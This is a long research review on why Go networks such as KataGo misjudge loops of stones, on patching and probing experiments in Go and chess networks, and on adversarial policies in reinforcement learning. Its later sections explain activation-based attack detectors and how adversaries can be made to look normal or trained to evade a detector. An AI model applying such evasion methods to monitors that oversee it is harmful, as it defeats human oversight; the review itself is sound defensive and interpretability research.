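The weaker change in the adversary game has at least two possible explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loop matters less there because the group is alive with or without it. But the open loop in that pair can still be closed with another move, and elsewhere in the paper they suspect that KataGo's network treats a loop missing one stone as complete. If so, both versions would trigger some of the same response, which would shrink the difference between them. Testing a living group with a permanently broken loop would help separate the two explanations.

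This also affects the control pair, which comes from the same game. The pair shows no change, but even opening the loop had a fairly weak effect in that game. A control from the human game, where opening the loop had a strong effect, would have been a harder test.

### A response to loops or to the expected winner

M4 and K15 might represent KataGo's estimate of who is winning rather than loops. In the two pairs where they changed most, breaking the loop also greatly changed KataGo's evaluation of the position. A channel that carried this evaluation would therefore change in both pairs, plausibly across the whole board. Its sign would depend on whose turn it is, because KataGo predicts from the point of view of the player to move. It would also change when retraining corrected the evaluation, and stay the same in the control pair, where a single irrelevant move should hardly affect who is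 ahead.

The adversary game is the main evidence against this reading, though it is one faint result and can't settle the matter. KataGo is winning in both versions and its group is safe, so its estimate of the winner should have changed less, but M4 and K15 still changed visibly.

A better test would use ordinary positions with no loop, where changing one stone decides whether a large group lives. If M4 and K15 changed there too, they would reflect a general evaluation of the group or the game. If they changed only when a loop opened or closed, the evidence that they respond specifically to loops would be much stronger.

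Under either reading, the network registers the loop in some form, since closing it changes both the activations and the evaluation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) conclude from losses by KataGo and similar programs that these programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. This is true in the sense that the programs lack a reliable concept of a loop that they can use to play well, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that the network processes a loop the same way as any other group. If it did, the original KataGo would evaluate both positions in each pair alike, and would be right about both or wrong about both.

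### How far three positions can go

Three loops are a small sample, and the researchers chose all of them. Loops in real games vary in size, location, number of liberties and the shape of the group inside them. People barely notice some of these differences, but Tseng and colleagues found that networks trained to resist one variant of the attack often lost to another. M4 and K15 might respond only to the kinds of loops in these three pairs. For comparison, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used 50 pairs of boards to study how Leela Zero reads a much simpler pattern, the ladder, in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board.

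The channel labels are also specific to one training run. The nine checkpoints all come from that run, so it makes sense to compare channel M4 in one with channel M4 in another. A network trained from different random starting weights could store the same information in any channel, or spread it over many. We therefore can't use M4 and K15 in this KataGo network to decide where to look in Leela Zero, even though people have beaten both programs with the same attack.

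More pairs would show how consistently M4 and K15 respond to loops, but not whether they cause KataGo's mistake. When a network misjudges a position, the wrong judgement can affect many channels, including some that later layers ignore. Wang and colleagues write that M4 and K15 may not be the root cause, since the retrained networks already differ before layer 26, but that the problem seems to affect these two channels most. They recommend studying the channels further and possibly making targeted changes to the network there.

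Activation patching could test whether the activations at M4 and K15 cause KataGo's error, by copying them from the position with the broken loop into the run on the intact one. Researchers have used this method on other game networks, including Leela Zero and the chess networks in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). If KataGo's evaluation stayed wrong after the copy, the activations at these two points would not be enough to explain the error, even though they stand out on the maps.

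## Why Go networks misjudge loops of stones

Comparing activations shows that parts of KataGo's network change when a loop closes, but it doesn't show what those parts compute or why the answer is wrong. In 2023, David Wu, KataGo's author, suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals between neighbouring stones. This would count each liberty once in a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop a total could travel all the way round, so the same liberties would be counted again and a doomed group would look safe.

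### Counting liberties by passing totals

The hypothesis starts from the fact that KataGo's convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, so information about one end of a long group takes many layers to reach the other. Global pooling spreads information across the board faster, but a board-wide average doesn't show which group a liberty belongs to.

Here is one simple rule of the kind Wu has in mind. Credit each liberty to one stone, and let own(i) be the number credited to stone i. In every round, the message from stone i to a neighbouring stone j in the same group is

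m(i→j) = own(i) + the sum of the latest messages to i from its other neighbours

The estimate at stone i is own(i) plus all the latest messages to i. The rule for i's message to j leaves out j's message to i, so that i doesn't send j's total directly back to j.

An example is a T-shaped group of four stones, with one in the centre and the others to its west, east and south. Opposing stones block most of the surrounding points, leaving two liberties beside the west stone and one each beside the east and south stones. In the first round, the centre receives 2, 1 and 1, so its estimate is 4. In the second, it passes 1 + 1 = 2 to the west stone and 2 + 1 = 3 to each of the others. Each stone adds its own liberties to what it has received, so all four estimates are now 4. Further rounds don't change them, because no new counts can arrive from the tips of the arms.

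Suppose a ring of eight stones surrounds one empty point, and there is one more liberty just south of the ring, so the true count is 2. If we credit the middle point to the north stone and the outer one to the south stone, the estimate at the east stone is correct after two rounds, when one liberty has arrived from each direction. Four rounds later, both liberties arrive again after going the long way around the ring.

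| Rounds | T-shaped group (true count 4) | Ring (true count 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 14 | 4 | 8 |

To count liberties correctly, the network would need its messages to record which ones they already include. Wu points out that this uses more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn.

He doesn't expect trouble with a ring this small, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and single-point eyes are extremely common in the training games. Large loops are different because a total could travel about 80 steps over KataGo's 40 blocks, enough to go round a 30-stone loop more than twice. But each layer has its own weights, and the layers need not all apply the same rule. The toy rule therefore shows how overcounting could happen, but not how large it would be in KataGo.

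### Evidence for the hypothesis

Wu removed the error in many positions by breaking the loop, whether most of the loop's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. He was answering a reader who doubted that the loop caused the error, since KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large loop, so KataGo's success on them suggests that the loop is the cause.

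He also ran test positions with loops through the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which are all independent programs modelled on AlphaZero. All three made the same large misjudgements, so an accident in KataGo's training is unlikely to be the cause.

The other half of the hypothesis is that training put little pressure on the network to learn anything better. Wu estimates that large loops which are not already safe for some other reason arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A counting rule that fails only on such loops would therefore work in nearly every game. After KataGo's developers set a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games to start from positions with loops, its predictions in many of these positions changed dramatically within two months. The network could evidently learn to judge at least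 some loops once it trained on more of them.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that a convolutional network with too few examples learned a rule that fails on loops, but he allowed that the details might be wrong. The evidence also supports the general idea better than it supports double counting. For example, the network might pass along a signal that a stretch of stones connects to something safe further on. In a loop, that signal could also circulate, making each stretch look safe because of the next one, without any counting. Breaking the loop would remove this error too.

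### Liberties or eyes

Miscounting liberties is unlikely to fully explain why KataGo misjudges loops of stones. The network's input already marks every group that has one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't need to count them when a capture is close. Yet KataGo often still predicts an almost certain win until the capture is one move away.

Wu has also suggested that the network counts a single eye as two. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, so this mistake would make the network treat a doomed group as completely safe. In the ring of eight stones, the middle point is an eye, and the same relay would produce a count of two eyes after six rounds. Overcounting liberties has a less certain effect, because a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and its surroundings are unconditionally alive. Wu said his tests of several networks suggested the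 same mistake with eyes, and he advised researchers to study eyes first because the network only has to count up to two.

Counting the same eye twice would also fit the timing of KataGo's collapse. A living group with two one-point eyes has exactly two liberties, so a false count of two eyes is compatible with an input that marks two liberties but not with one that marks a single liberty. This is only an inference from when the forecast changes, but researchers could check it by building loops with the same number of liberties and different numbers of eyes.

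Networks may not count literal liberties. Expert players care about how many moves the opponent would need to capture a group, including preparatory moves. Capturing a group with two liberties can take three moves if the opponent must connect some stones before filling one of them. Wu expects a strong network to compute something similar. He also notes that Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left, which suggests that it relies on many overlapping rules of thumb. A researcher who searches the activations for one exact count might therefore find nothing, even if a related quantity circulates around the loop.

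### A Go network without neighbour-to-neighbour relays

If the relay causes the error, a network that connects distant points directly, such as a transformer, might avoid it. Wu wrote that a transformer could turn out better or worse, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

Tseng and colleagues then trained one. They replaced KataGo's convolutional trunk with a vision transformer, a design that researchers developed for images. It divides the board, padded to 20×20, into 100 patches of 2×2 points. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every patch collect information from every other patch in one step:

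new information at patch i = Σ a(i, j) × v(j)

The sum runs over all patches j, and v(j) is the information from patch j. The weights a(i, j) add up to 1 and depend on the contents of patches i and j. Two stones at opposite ends of a loop can therefore affect each other in a single layer.

The training data mattered as much as the design. Earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by convolutional programs or people, and could have picked up those players' blind spots. Tseng and colleagues used only their own transformers' self-play games. They trained networks of 4, 8 and then 16 layers, and each larger network first learned from the smaller ones' games. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor.

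*Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that the transformer plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move and slightly above them with 65,536. The paper also reports that it won two of three games against professionals. It beat the 7-dan Yilun Yang, then lost to the 4-dan Ryan Li after going wrong in a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. KataGo's developers had fixed the same weakness in KataGo with specially chosen training positions, which the transformer never saw. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the transformer won.

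The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. That is a high rate for a player that loses to amateurs. After Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing loops, though it tended to build small groups inside them and to leave little open space on the board.

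This attack took 409 V100 days of extra training, almost three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer itself, and it started from an adversary that had already learned to beat KataGo. The compute figure alone therefore can't show that the weakness is easy to find. Kellin Pelrine's win is better evidence that it is. He beat the transformer by hand at the same 65,536 visits, with the same general plan he had used against KataGo. He had built his inner group by move 56, the loop was doomed after move 208, and the program resigned at move 244.

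### What the transformer test rules out

A network without a convolutional trunk can still misjudge loops, so convolution is not a necessary cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network with similar settings as a control, and the transformer's adversary easily beat it too, so the attack doesn't depend on anything peculiar to transformers.

The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer, so transformers may have a slight advantage. But both kinds of network became more vulnerable as they got stronger, and the transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of decreasing.

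Sixteen layers may be too few to analyse a large loop, even with attention. If so, the transformer should do much better on small boards, where loops are shorter, but it also lost to its adversary on 13×13 boards. The researchers also built an 11×11 position with a loop that the transformer misjudged even with 512 visits. They therefore doubt that a slightly deeper transformer would help, but they don't rule out a much deeper one or another design.

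*Adversarial policies in Go* goes further and rules out convolution as the root cause of the weakness, which the experiment doesn't quite support. Convolutional networks might still fail because of their relays, even if transformers fail on the same positions for a different reason. A transformer could also learn its own relay, since its attention can concentrate on neighbouring patches. The new network also kept KataGo's input features and output layers.

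Other experiments with network design are harder to interpret because the networks learned from other players' games. The same researchers had earlier trained networks with larger convolution windows on old KataGo games, and the larger windows didn't help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), by Tseng and colleagues, describes a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, and compares the hybrid's evaluations with the true ones in 24 games from the cyclic adversary. They describe the hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network, but still vulnerable.

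#### Self-play or scarce data

Convolution is not a necessary cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An agent that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may explore too little and learn a way of judging groups that fails on loops. They also leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally.

Scarce data alone could explain why the networks misjudge loops. Large unsettled loops are also rare in professional games, so a network trained only on human games would see few of them. In self-play, both sides also share the same misjudgement. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one network on human games and another on self-play, with the same number of loops in each training set. If both networks misjudged loops equally often, scarcity would be enough to explain the weakness.

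Wu's reply to readers of the transformer study also points to scarcity. Some readers wondered whether the attacks on different networks exposed different flaws, since the loops looked different. Wu thought the particular variant meant little, because an adversary has no reason to look for a second method once it finds one that works. He then listed ways in which loops can vary:

- the loop may have a large eye, a small eye or none
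- its stones may connect solidly or loosely
- the group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled
- the loop may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both
- the fight may or may not involve a ko

These alone give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 kinds, before counting the loop's size or any group's liberties. If loops occurred in 0.1% of games and every kind were equally common, each kind would appear about once in 108,000 games. Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them. Wu argues that what a network learns from ordinary fights carries over poorly to loops.

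This makes the hypothesis harder to test from games alone. One faulty rule would produce errors on many kinds of loop, but so would many separate gaps in the network's knowledge. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to intervene on the network itself, which they have already done with two similar programs.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Haoxing Du looked for the part of Leela Zero's network that computes whether a ladder works. A ladder is a diagonal chase that fails if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, stands in the attacker's path. Many Go programs receive the outcome of ladders as part of their input, but Leela Zero receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so its network must detect the breaker itself.

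In Du's 50 pairs of boards, one board in each pair had a breaker and the other did not. On a logarithmic average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker while copying in some of the activations from its partner. If L is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability, the effect of such a patch is

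(L patched − L without breaker) / (L with breaker − L without breaker)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it accounts for the whole difference between the two boards. Copying channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 0.80, which is like cutting the move's probability from 40% to about 6%. This required copying only 1,805 numbers (5 layers × 361 board points). The next-largest effect was 0.16, from channel 244.

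Channel 118 carries information about a possible ladder breaker, while other parts of the network recognise the ladder itself. When Du moved a stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely but channel 118 stayed almost the same. A channel can therefore strongly affect a judgement without representing the pattern a researcher had in mind. The same could be true of the two KataGo channels that stand out in layer 26 when a loop opens or closes.

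Leela Zero also seems to use a different breaker channel for each of the four diagonal directions a ladder can run. A person sees these as one pattern, but a convolutional network has to learn each orientation separately. If KataGo also learns different loops separately, the channels that matter for one loop may not matter for another.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used patching to study a longer chain of reasoning. They tested whether the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modeled on AlphaZero, looks ahead to future moves when it runs without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

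They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one does not. For each puzzle, they chose a small alteration to the board that greatly changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the difference would depend on something deeper than rules of thumb. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square at a time, and measured the drop in the correct move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

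Some of the largest effects came from the square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply, even though that square plays no part in the immediate move. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which is enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

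The researchers then traced how this information reaches the first move. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that connection, one of roughly 1.5 million attention weights, to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5.

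#### What probes add

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict where the later move would land. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

where h(y) holds the network's activations on square y and t is the first move's destination. The training adjusts the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe then picks the square with the highest score, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

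A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz used probes to read the opponent's future replies from the activations, but patching the squares of those replies gave no clear sign that they affected the chosen move. The network may still use them, because patching one square at a time can miss an effect that many parts of the network share.

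Cruz also extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, counting both players' moves. The network's use of these later moves depended heavily on the kind of position. The fifth move's square mattered a great deal in some groups of puzzles and hardly at all in others. He also patched positions with two equally good continuations. Disturbing the later move of one often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it evaluates both.

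### Correct answers that later layers override

KataGo's network might evaluate a loop correctly in one layer and then override that evaluation in a later one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this kind of failure in the same chess network. They fed the activations from each layer through the network's final output stage, which shows what move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the full network played a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

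The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe could read the later move's destination in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the puzzles the network solved. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that late layers favour safe play.

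To test this, the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the outcome, but the change did more than restore lost answers. In a general set of puzzles, the altered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that the network had previously solved.

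When the researchers ran the program's own self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. The network learns to imitate those visits, so training on these puzzles would have favored the correct move. But such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a rule that works well in ordinary games. Wu explains the errors on loops similarly, as the result of a rule that works almost everywhere and too few exceptions in training to correct it.

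If something similar happens in KataGo, a middle layer might encode that the loop is dying, and later layers might override this because large, well-connected groups are nearly always safe. The network could then represent a dying loop even though its final output misjudges it. Researchers could check by applying KataGo's output layers to the activations from each block. Du did this with Leela Zero on ordinary positions and found that the most likely moves began to stand out by about layer 10, although the full output stayed noisy until after layer 30. Researchers would therefore need to compare middle-layer forecasts for loops carefully with those for ordinary groups.

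### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a patching experiment on loops in KataGo, although its weights are public and Wang and colleagues have made matched pairs of boards with complete and broken loops. Du thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works, but a related project on liberty counting made little progress.

The basic experiment would run the network on the board with the complete loop and replace the two suspect channels in layer 26 with their values from the board with the broken loop. This changes 2 × 361 = 722 of the layer's 92,416 numbers. With v for the network's estimated chance of winning, the effect is

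(v patched − v complete) / (v broken − v complete)

Suppose the estimate is 95% with the complete loop and 10% with the broken one, and the patch lowers the 95% to 30%. The effect is then (0.30 − 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.95) = 0.76, so most of the error passes through those two channels. An effect near zero would mean either that the channels don't matter or that others carry the same information. Patching more channels, or the same two in several consecutive layers, would help show which.

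Copying in the opposite direction tests whether activations from the complete loop are enough to produce the error. If they made the network misjudge the board with the broken loop, which it otherwise judges correctly, they would be enough.

Even a large effect would need further tests, because the two channels may simply carry the network's estimate of who is winning. Patching such channels would change the forecast in any position, whatever had caused the mistake. Three comparisons would help:

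- Patch the same channels in ordinary positions where one stone decides whether a large group lives. A similar effect there would point to a general estimate of who is winning.
- Patch earlier layers to find where the error first appears. Copying every activation in an early layer would correct the forecast automatically, so the aim is to find the smallest set that does.
- Use a position where one move still saves the loop, and see whether the patch raises that move's probability. A better forecast alone wouldn't help KataGo to defend.

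Patching can also produce false positives. It combines activations from two boards, which can create a mixture that no real position would produce, and this may disturb the forecast for reasons unrelated to loops. Copying the same channels from unrelated boards would show how much disturbance to expect from patching alone.

None of this would show that the network counts anything twice. To test this, researchers could train a probe to predict the number of eyes, or of liberties above three, in groups without loops, and then apply it to loops. If Wu is right about eyes, the probe should output two eyes for a loop that has one. The error should appear only after enough layers for information to travel round the loop, so it should appear in a later layer for a longer loop. Shifting the activations so that the probe outputs one eye should also make KataGo's forecast more accurate. If the probe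 outputs the correct number at every layer and KataGo still predicts a win, the mistake must lie in how later layers use the count.

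## Using a victim's activations to attack it or to detect attack

A victim's activations can be useful even to people who can't yet explain them. An attacker can give the activations to an adversary as extra input, and a defender can monitor them for signs of an attack.

### Adversaries that see inside the victim

Casper and colleagues tested attacks in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each agent controls a team of 11. They trained 20 victims for 50 million timesteps each, then trained four kinds of adversary against them, also for 50 million timesteps. At every timestep, all four kinds saw the same map of both teams, the ball and the active player, but they received different information from the victim's network.

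| Adversary | Extra input from the victim | p value against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | – |
| Action and value | Probabilities of its 19 actions, and its value estimate | 0.006 |
| Activations | Its last layer before the actions and value | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

All three white-box adversaries outperformed the control, and the low p values make chance an unlikely explanation. The two with access to activations scored as well after 5 million timesteps as the control did after 50 million.

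Casper and colleagues had expected each input to help the adversary for a different reason. The action probabilities show what the victim is about to do. The victim's value estimate is roughly the negative of the adversary's, so the adversary needn't learn its own from scratch. The activations show how the victim represents the match.

These activations contain no new facts about the match, because the victim computes them from the same map that the adversary sees. In principle, the control could learn by trial and error to predict the victim's behaviour from the map alone, but the white-box adversaries get this information directly. The last layer determines the action probabilities and the value estimate, so an adversary that sees its activations has all the information in those outputs. That adversary's stronger result suggests that the layer contains other useful information, or presents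 the same information in a more usable form.

The experiment doesn't show that the adversaries used the activations to find weaknesses. After 50 million timesteps of football, a network has probably learned features that would help any player, such as which player will reach the ball first. An adversary that starts from random weights but is given these features doesn't have to learn them itself, so it may simply become a good player sooner. Casper and colleagues call a policy adversarial if it makes the victim fail, so a good all-round player would qualify. A useful control would give the adversary the activations of a different victim, run on the same match. If those helped just as much, the benefit would come from general football knowledge.

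The experiment also can't show which features matter or why, because the adversary received the whole layer at once. Withholding a few units at a time would be a first step toward finding out.

A white-box adversary needs access to the victim's network during play as well as training, because the activations are part of its input. Casper and colleagues argue that this favours developers, who have the weights and can look for faults before release. But they found no benefit when they tried to use such adversaries to make agents more robust. In a separate test with a simulated running robot, training against a white-box adversary was not clearly better than training against an ordinary one.

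### How a detector would work

A detector starts with a reference set of activations from normal play. It scores new activations by how unusual they are compared with this set, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm during normal play. A higher threshold lowers that rate but makes the detector miss more attacks.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a detector for Atari games. They record f(s), the activations just before the output layer in state s, and group them by the action the agent chose. Each action c then has a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, and the score is

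M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest group, scaled by how much that group normally varies in each direction. If each group follows a Gaussian distribution, a standard formula gives the threshold. For activations compressed to 10 numbers, about 1% of normal states should have a scaled squared distance above 23.2 from their own group's mean. Real activations may not be Gaussian, so it is safer to score some normal games left out of the reference set and choose the threshold that only 1% of their states exceed.

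Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high if the detector checks every timestep separately. If false alarms were independent, 1 − 0.99^172 = 82% of normal games lasting 172 timesteps would have at least one. The real figure would be lower because successive timesteps are similar, but a practical detector still has to combine evidence over time. But averaging can hide an attack. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), a detector that averaged over each robot's actions flagged one hostile robot at the start, then stopped flagging it after a run of normal actions.

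Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on noisy images, deliberately altered images and images from other Atari games. None of these tests involved an opponent.

### A detector for adversarial goalies

In *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours* (2023), Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion tested a detector on adversarial policies in *Kick and Defend*. They recorded the kickers' 128 activations in 4,500 games against Gleave and colleagues' adversarial goalies and 4,500 against normal ones. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they trained the detector on examples of the attack as well as normal play.

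Using a single timestep, the best of four standard methods identified the type of goalie only 71% of the time. If the data included every timestep, always answering "adversarial" would have been right about 62% of the time, because adversarial games lasted 296 timesteps on average and normal ones 184.

A recurrent network given the activations from a whole game classified games correctly 98% of the time. To use it during play, the researchers averaged its last 35 outputs and raised an alarm when the average fell below a threshold. This flagged 98.4% of adversarial games, on average about 36% of the way through, and wrongly flagged 0.8% of normal ones. Making the kicker ignore the goalie's movements after an alarm raised the kicker's win rate against adversaries by about 17%.

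The 0.8% false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it represents one game out of about 122. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 4.5%. The thresholds also seem to have been chosen using the same 250 games as the reported results, since the totals match.

A bigger limitation is that the test games used the same goalies as the training games, so the network may have learned to recognise those particular players. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing detectors on kinds of anomaly held out during development. Here, that would require both new adversaries and new normal goalies. In *Sumo Humans*, unfamiliar but competent wrestlers triggered activations as unusual as a random opponent did, so a new normal goalie might well set off false alarms.

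When the researchers added a goalie that moved at random, the detector still separated normal play from the rest, but it could tell adversarial from random play only 68% of the time. They consider this unimportant, since real opponents rarely act randomly and the kicker can safely ignore one that does. Still, it suggests that the detector mostly responds to unusual play, whether or not that play is dangerous.

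Activations also had no clear advantage over the kicker's raw observations, which gave 98.4% accuracy on whole games and no false alarms during play. Caulfield Curley and colleagues suggest that a detector based on activations might transfer more easily to other games, but they didn't test this.

This appears to be the only published detector that uses a victim's activations to spot adversarial policies in a competitive game. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, mapped the activations of simulated predators chasing adversarial prey and saw a clear difference from normal prey, but they didn't build a detector. More recent work covers neighbouring problems:

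- Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use agents' observations of one another to detect attacks in cooperative games.
- *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, such as stuck actuators and delayed observations, in a lunar-landing game with no opponent.
- *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) does use activations, but to find malicious agents in teams of language models.

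### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

In the *Kick and Defend* test, about half the games were attacks. In normal use, attacks would probably be much rarer. If a fraction r of games are attacks, and the detector flags a fraction d of attacks and f of normal games, then

share of alarms that are real = r d / (r d + (1 − r) f)

The table applies this to 100,000 games, with d = 98.4% and f = 0.8%.

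| Share of games that are attacks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,200 | 400 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 984 | 792 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 799 | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 800 | 1.2% |

If one game in 1,000 is an attack, eight of every nine alarms are false, even though the detector is right about 99% of the time. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. It would take about 3,000 normal games without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

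The harm from false alarms depends on how the victim responds to an alarm. In *You Shall Not Pass*, blinding the runner raised its win rate against the adversary by 85 percentage points but cut its win rate against the normal blocker by 31. Blinding the runner after every alarm therefore raises its overall win rate only if more than 31 / (85 + 31) = 27% of alarms are real. With one attack in 1,000 games, a detector as accurate as the one in the table would make this runner lose more often overall.

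A milder response, such as handing control to a person, would make false alarms less harmful. But *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that operators can learn to ignore real alarms when false ones are frequent.

### Adversaries that look normal

None of the adversaries in these tests was designed to avoid detection. The collapsed blocker is so strange that a person can spot it in a still image. An attacker might accept fewer wins in return for an adversary that looks more like an ordinary player.

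*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who alters what a victim observes can sometimes harm it without changing how often it makes each observation. In those cases, no detector can do better than guessing. An opponent that acts within the rules but wins more often than a normal player can't hide this well over complete, fully recorded games, because the records include the results. However, the difference may become clear only as the victim loses, which is too late for a warning.

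Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, limit how far the adversary can depart from normal behaviour. At each step, it follows its adversarial policy with probability ε and a normal player's policy the rest of the time:

π = (1 − ε) π_normal + ε π_adversarial

They prove that this also limits how much the states in the game can change. To measure the change, they take the difference in how often each state occurs, with later states counting for less, and add up the sizes of these differences. The total is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the two sets of states don't overlap at all. It can never exceed

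2γε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. A small enough ε therefore guarantees that the victim meets mostly familiar states.

With a typical γ of 0.99, though, the bound is useful only if ε is tiny. At ε = 0.001 the change is at most 0.198, but at ε = 0.01 the limit is 1.98, which rules out almost nothing. A second bound limits the change in the victim's total reward to 2ε / (1 − γ)². If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, and ε = 0.001 allows a loss of up to 20. The proof therefore doesn't show that an attack can do severe damage while staying hidden, because an ε small enough to guarantee stealth also limits the damage.

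Liu and colleagues' experiments go further than the proof. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game, an adversary restricted to ε = 0.2 changed the victim's observations much less than an unrestricted one that won equally often. This is good evidence that attacks needn't look as strange as the collapsing blocker, and that a detector tuned to such obvious attacks could miss others that are just as successful. But the researchers dropped features that varied little before comparing individual features, and a small shift in a dropped feature can be what sets off a detector.

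They also measured states, not activations. For a network without memory, the proven limit applies to activations too, because the network computes them from the state, and that computation can't make two sets of states easier to tell apart. The experimental result doesn't necessarily apply to activations, since a network can turn a small change in its input into a large change in its activations.

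Activations can reveal an attack that blends into its surroundings, at least when someone has planted the weakness. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained an agent to avoid lava while crossing a grid, but to walk into it when the patches of lava formed a cross. Their detector counted how many of 64 units had activations outside their usual range, as measured over 10,000 normal episodes. With the best settings, it caught 92% of episodes containing the cross, with 3% false alarms. But this agent had been trained to react to the cross, which probably made its activations unusually distinctive, so a weakness that arises by accident may be harder to detect this way.

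Activation detectors still need to be tested against adversaries trained to evade them. An attacker with access to the detector could subtract the detector's score from the adversary's reward, so that the adversary learns to win without being detected. Casper and colleagues' method could help by letting the adversary observe the victim's activations, which it needs to keep normal.

For KataGo, watching for one known weakness may be more practical than watching for strange play in general. A short program could find large loops on the board, without reading any activations, and make KataGo search longer. Large, unsettled loops are rare, so an alarm limited to them would rarely go off, and a false alarm would use only some extra computing time. But extra search doesn't always save the loop, and this kind of alarm can cover only weaknesses that someone has already found.

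## Retraining victims against their adversaries

The most direct defence against a known attack is to add it to the victim's training. Retraining also tests the victim's network. If the victim learns to beat the attack, its network can represent whatever it misjudged before. Training a new adversary against the retrained victim can then show whether the victim learned something general or only the examples.

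### Retrained runners

Gleave and colleagues retrained two copies of the runner from *You Shall Not Pass*. One played only against the collapsing blocker, while the other faced either that blocker or a normal one, picked at random for each game. In both cases the collapsing blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, so even the runner's small network can learn to get past an opponent on the ground.

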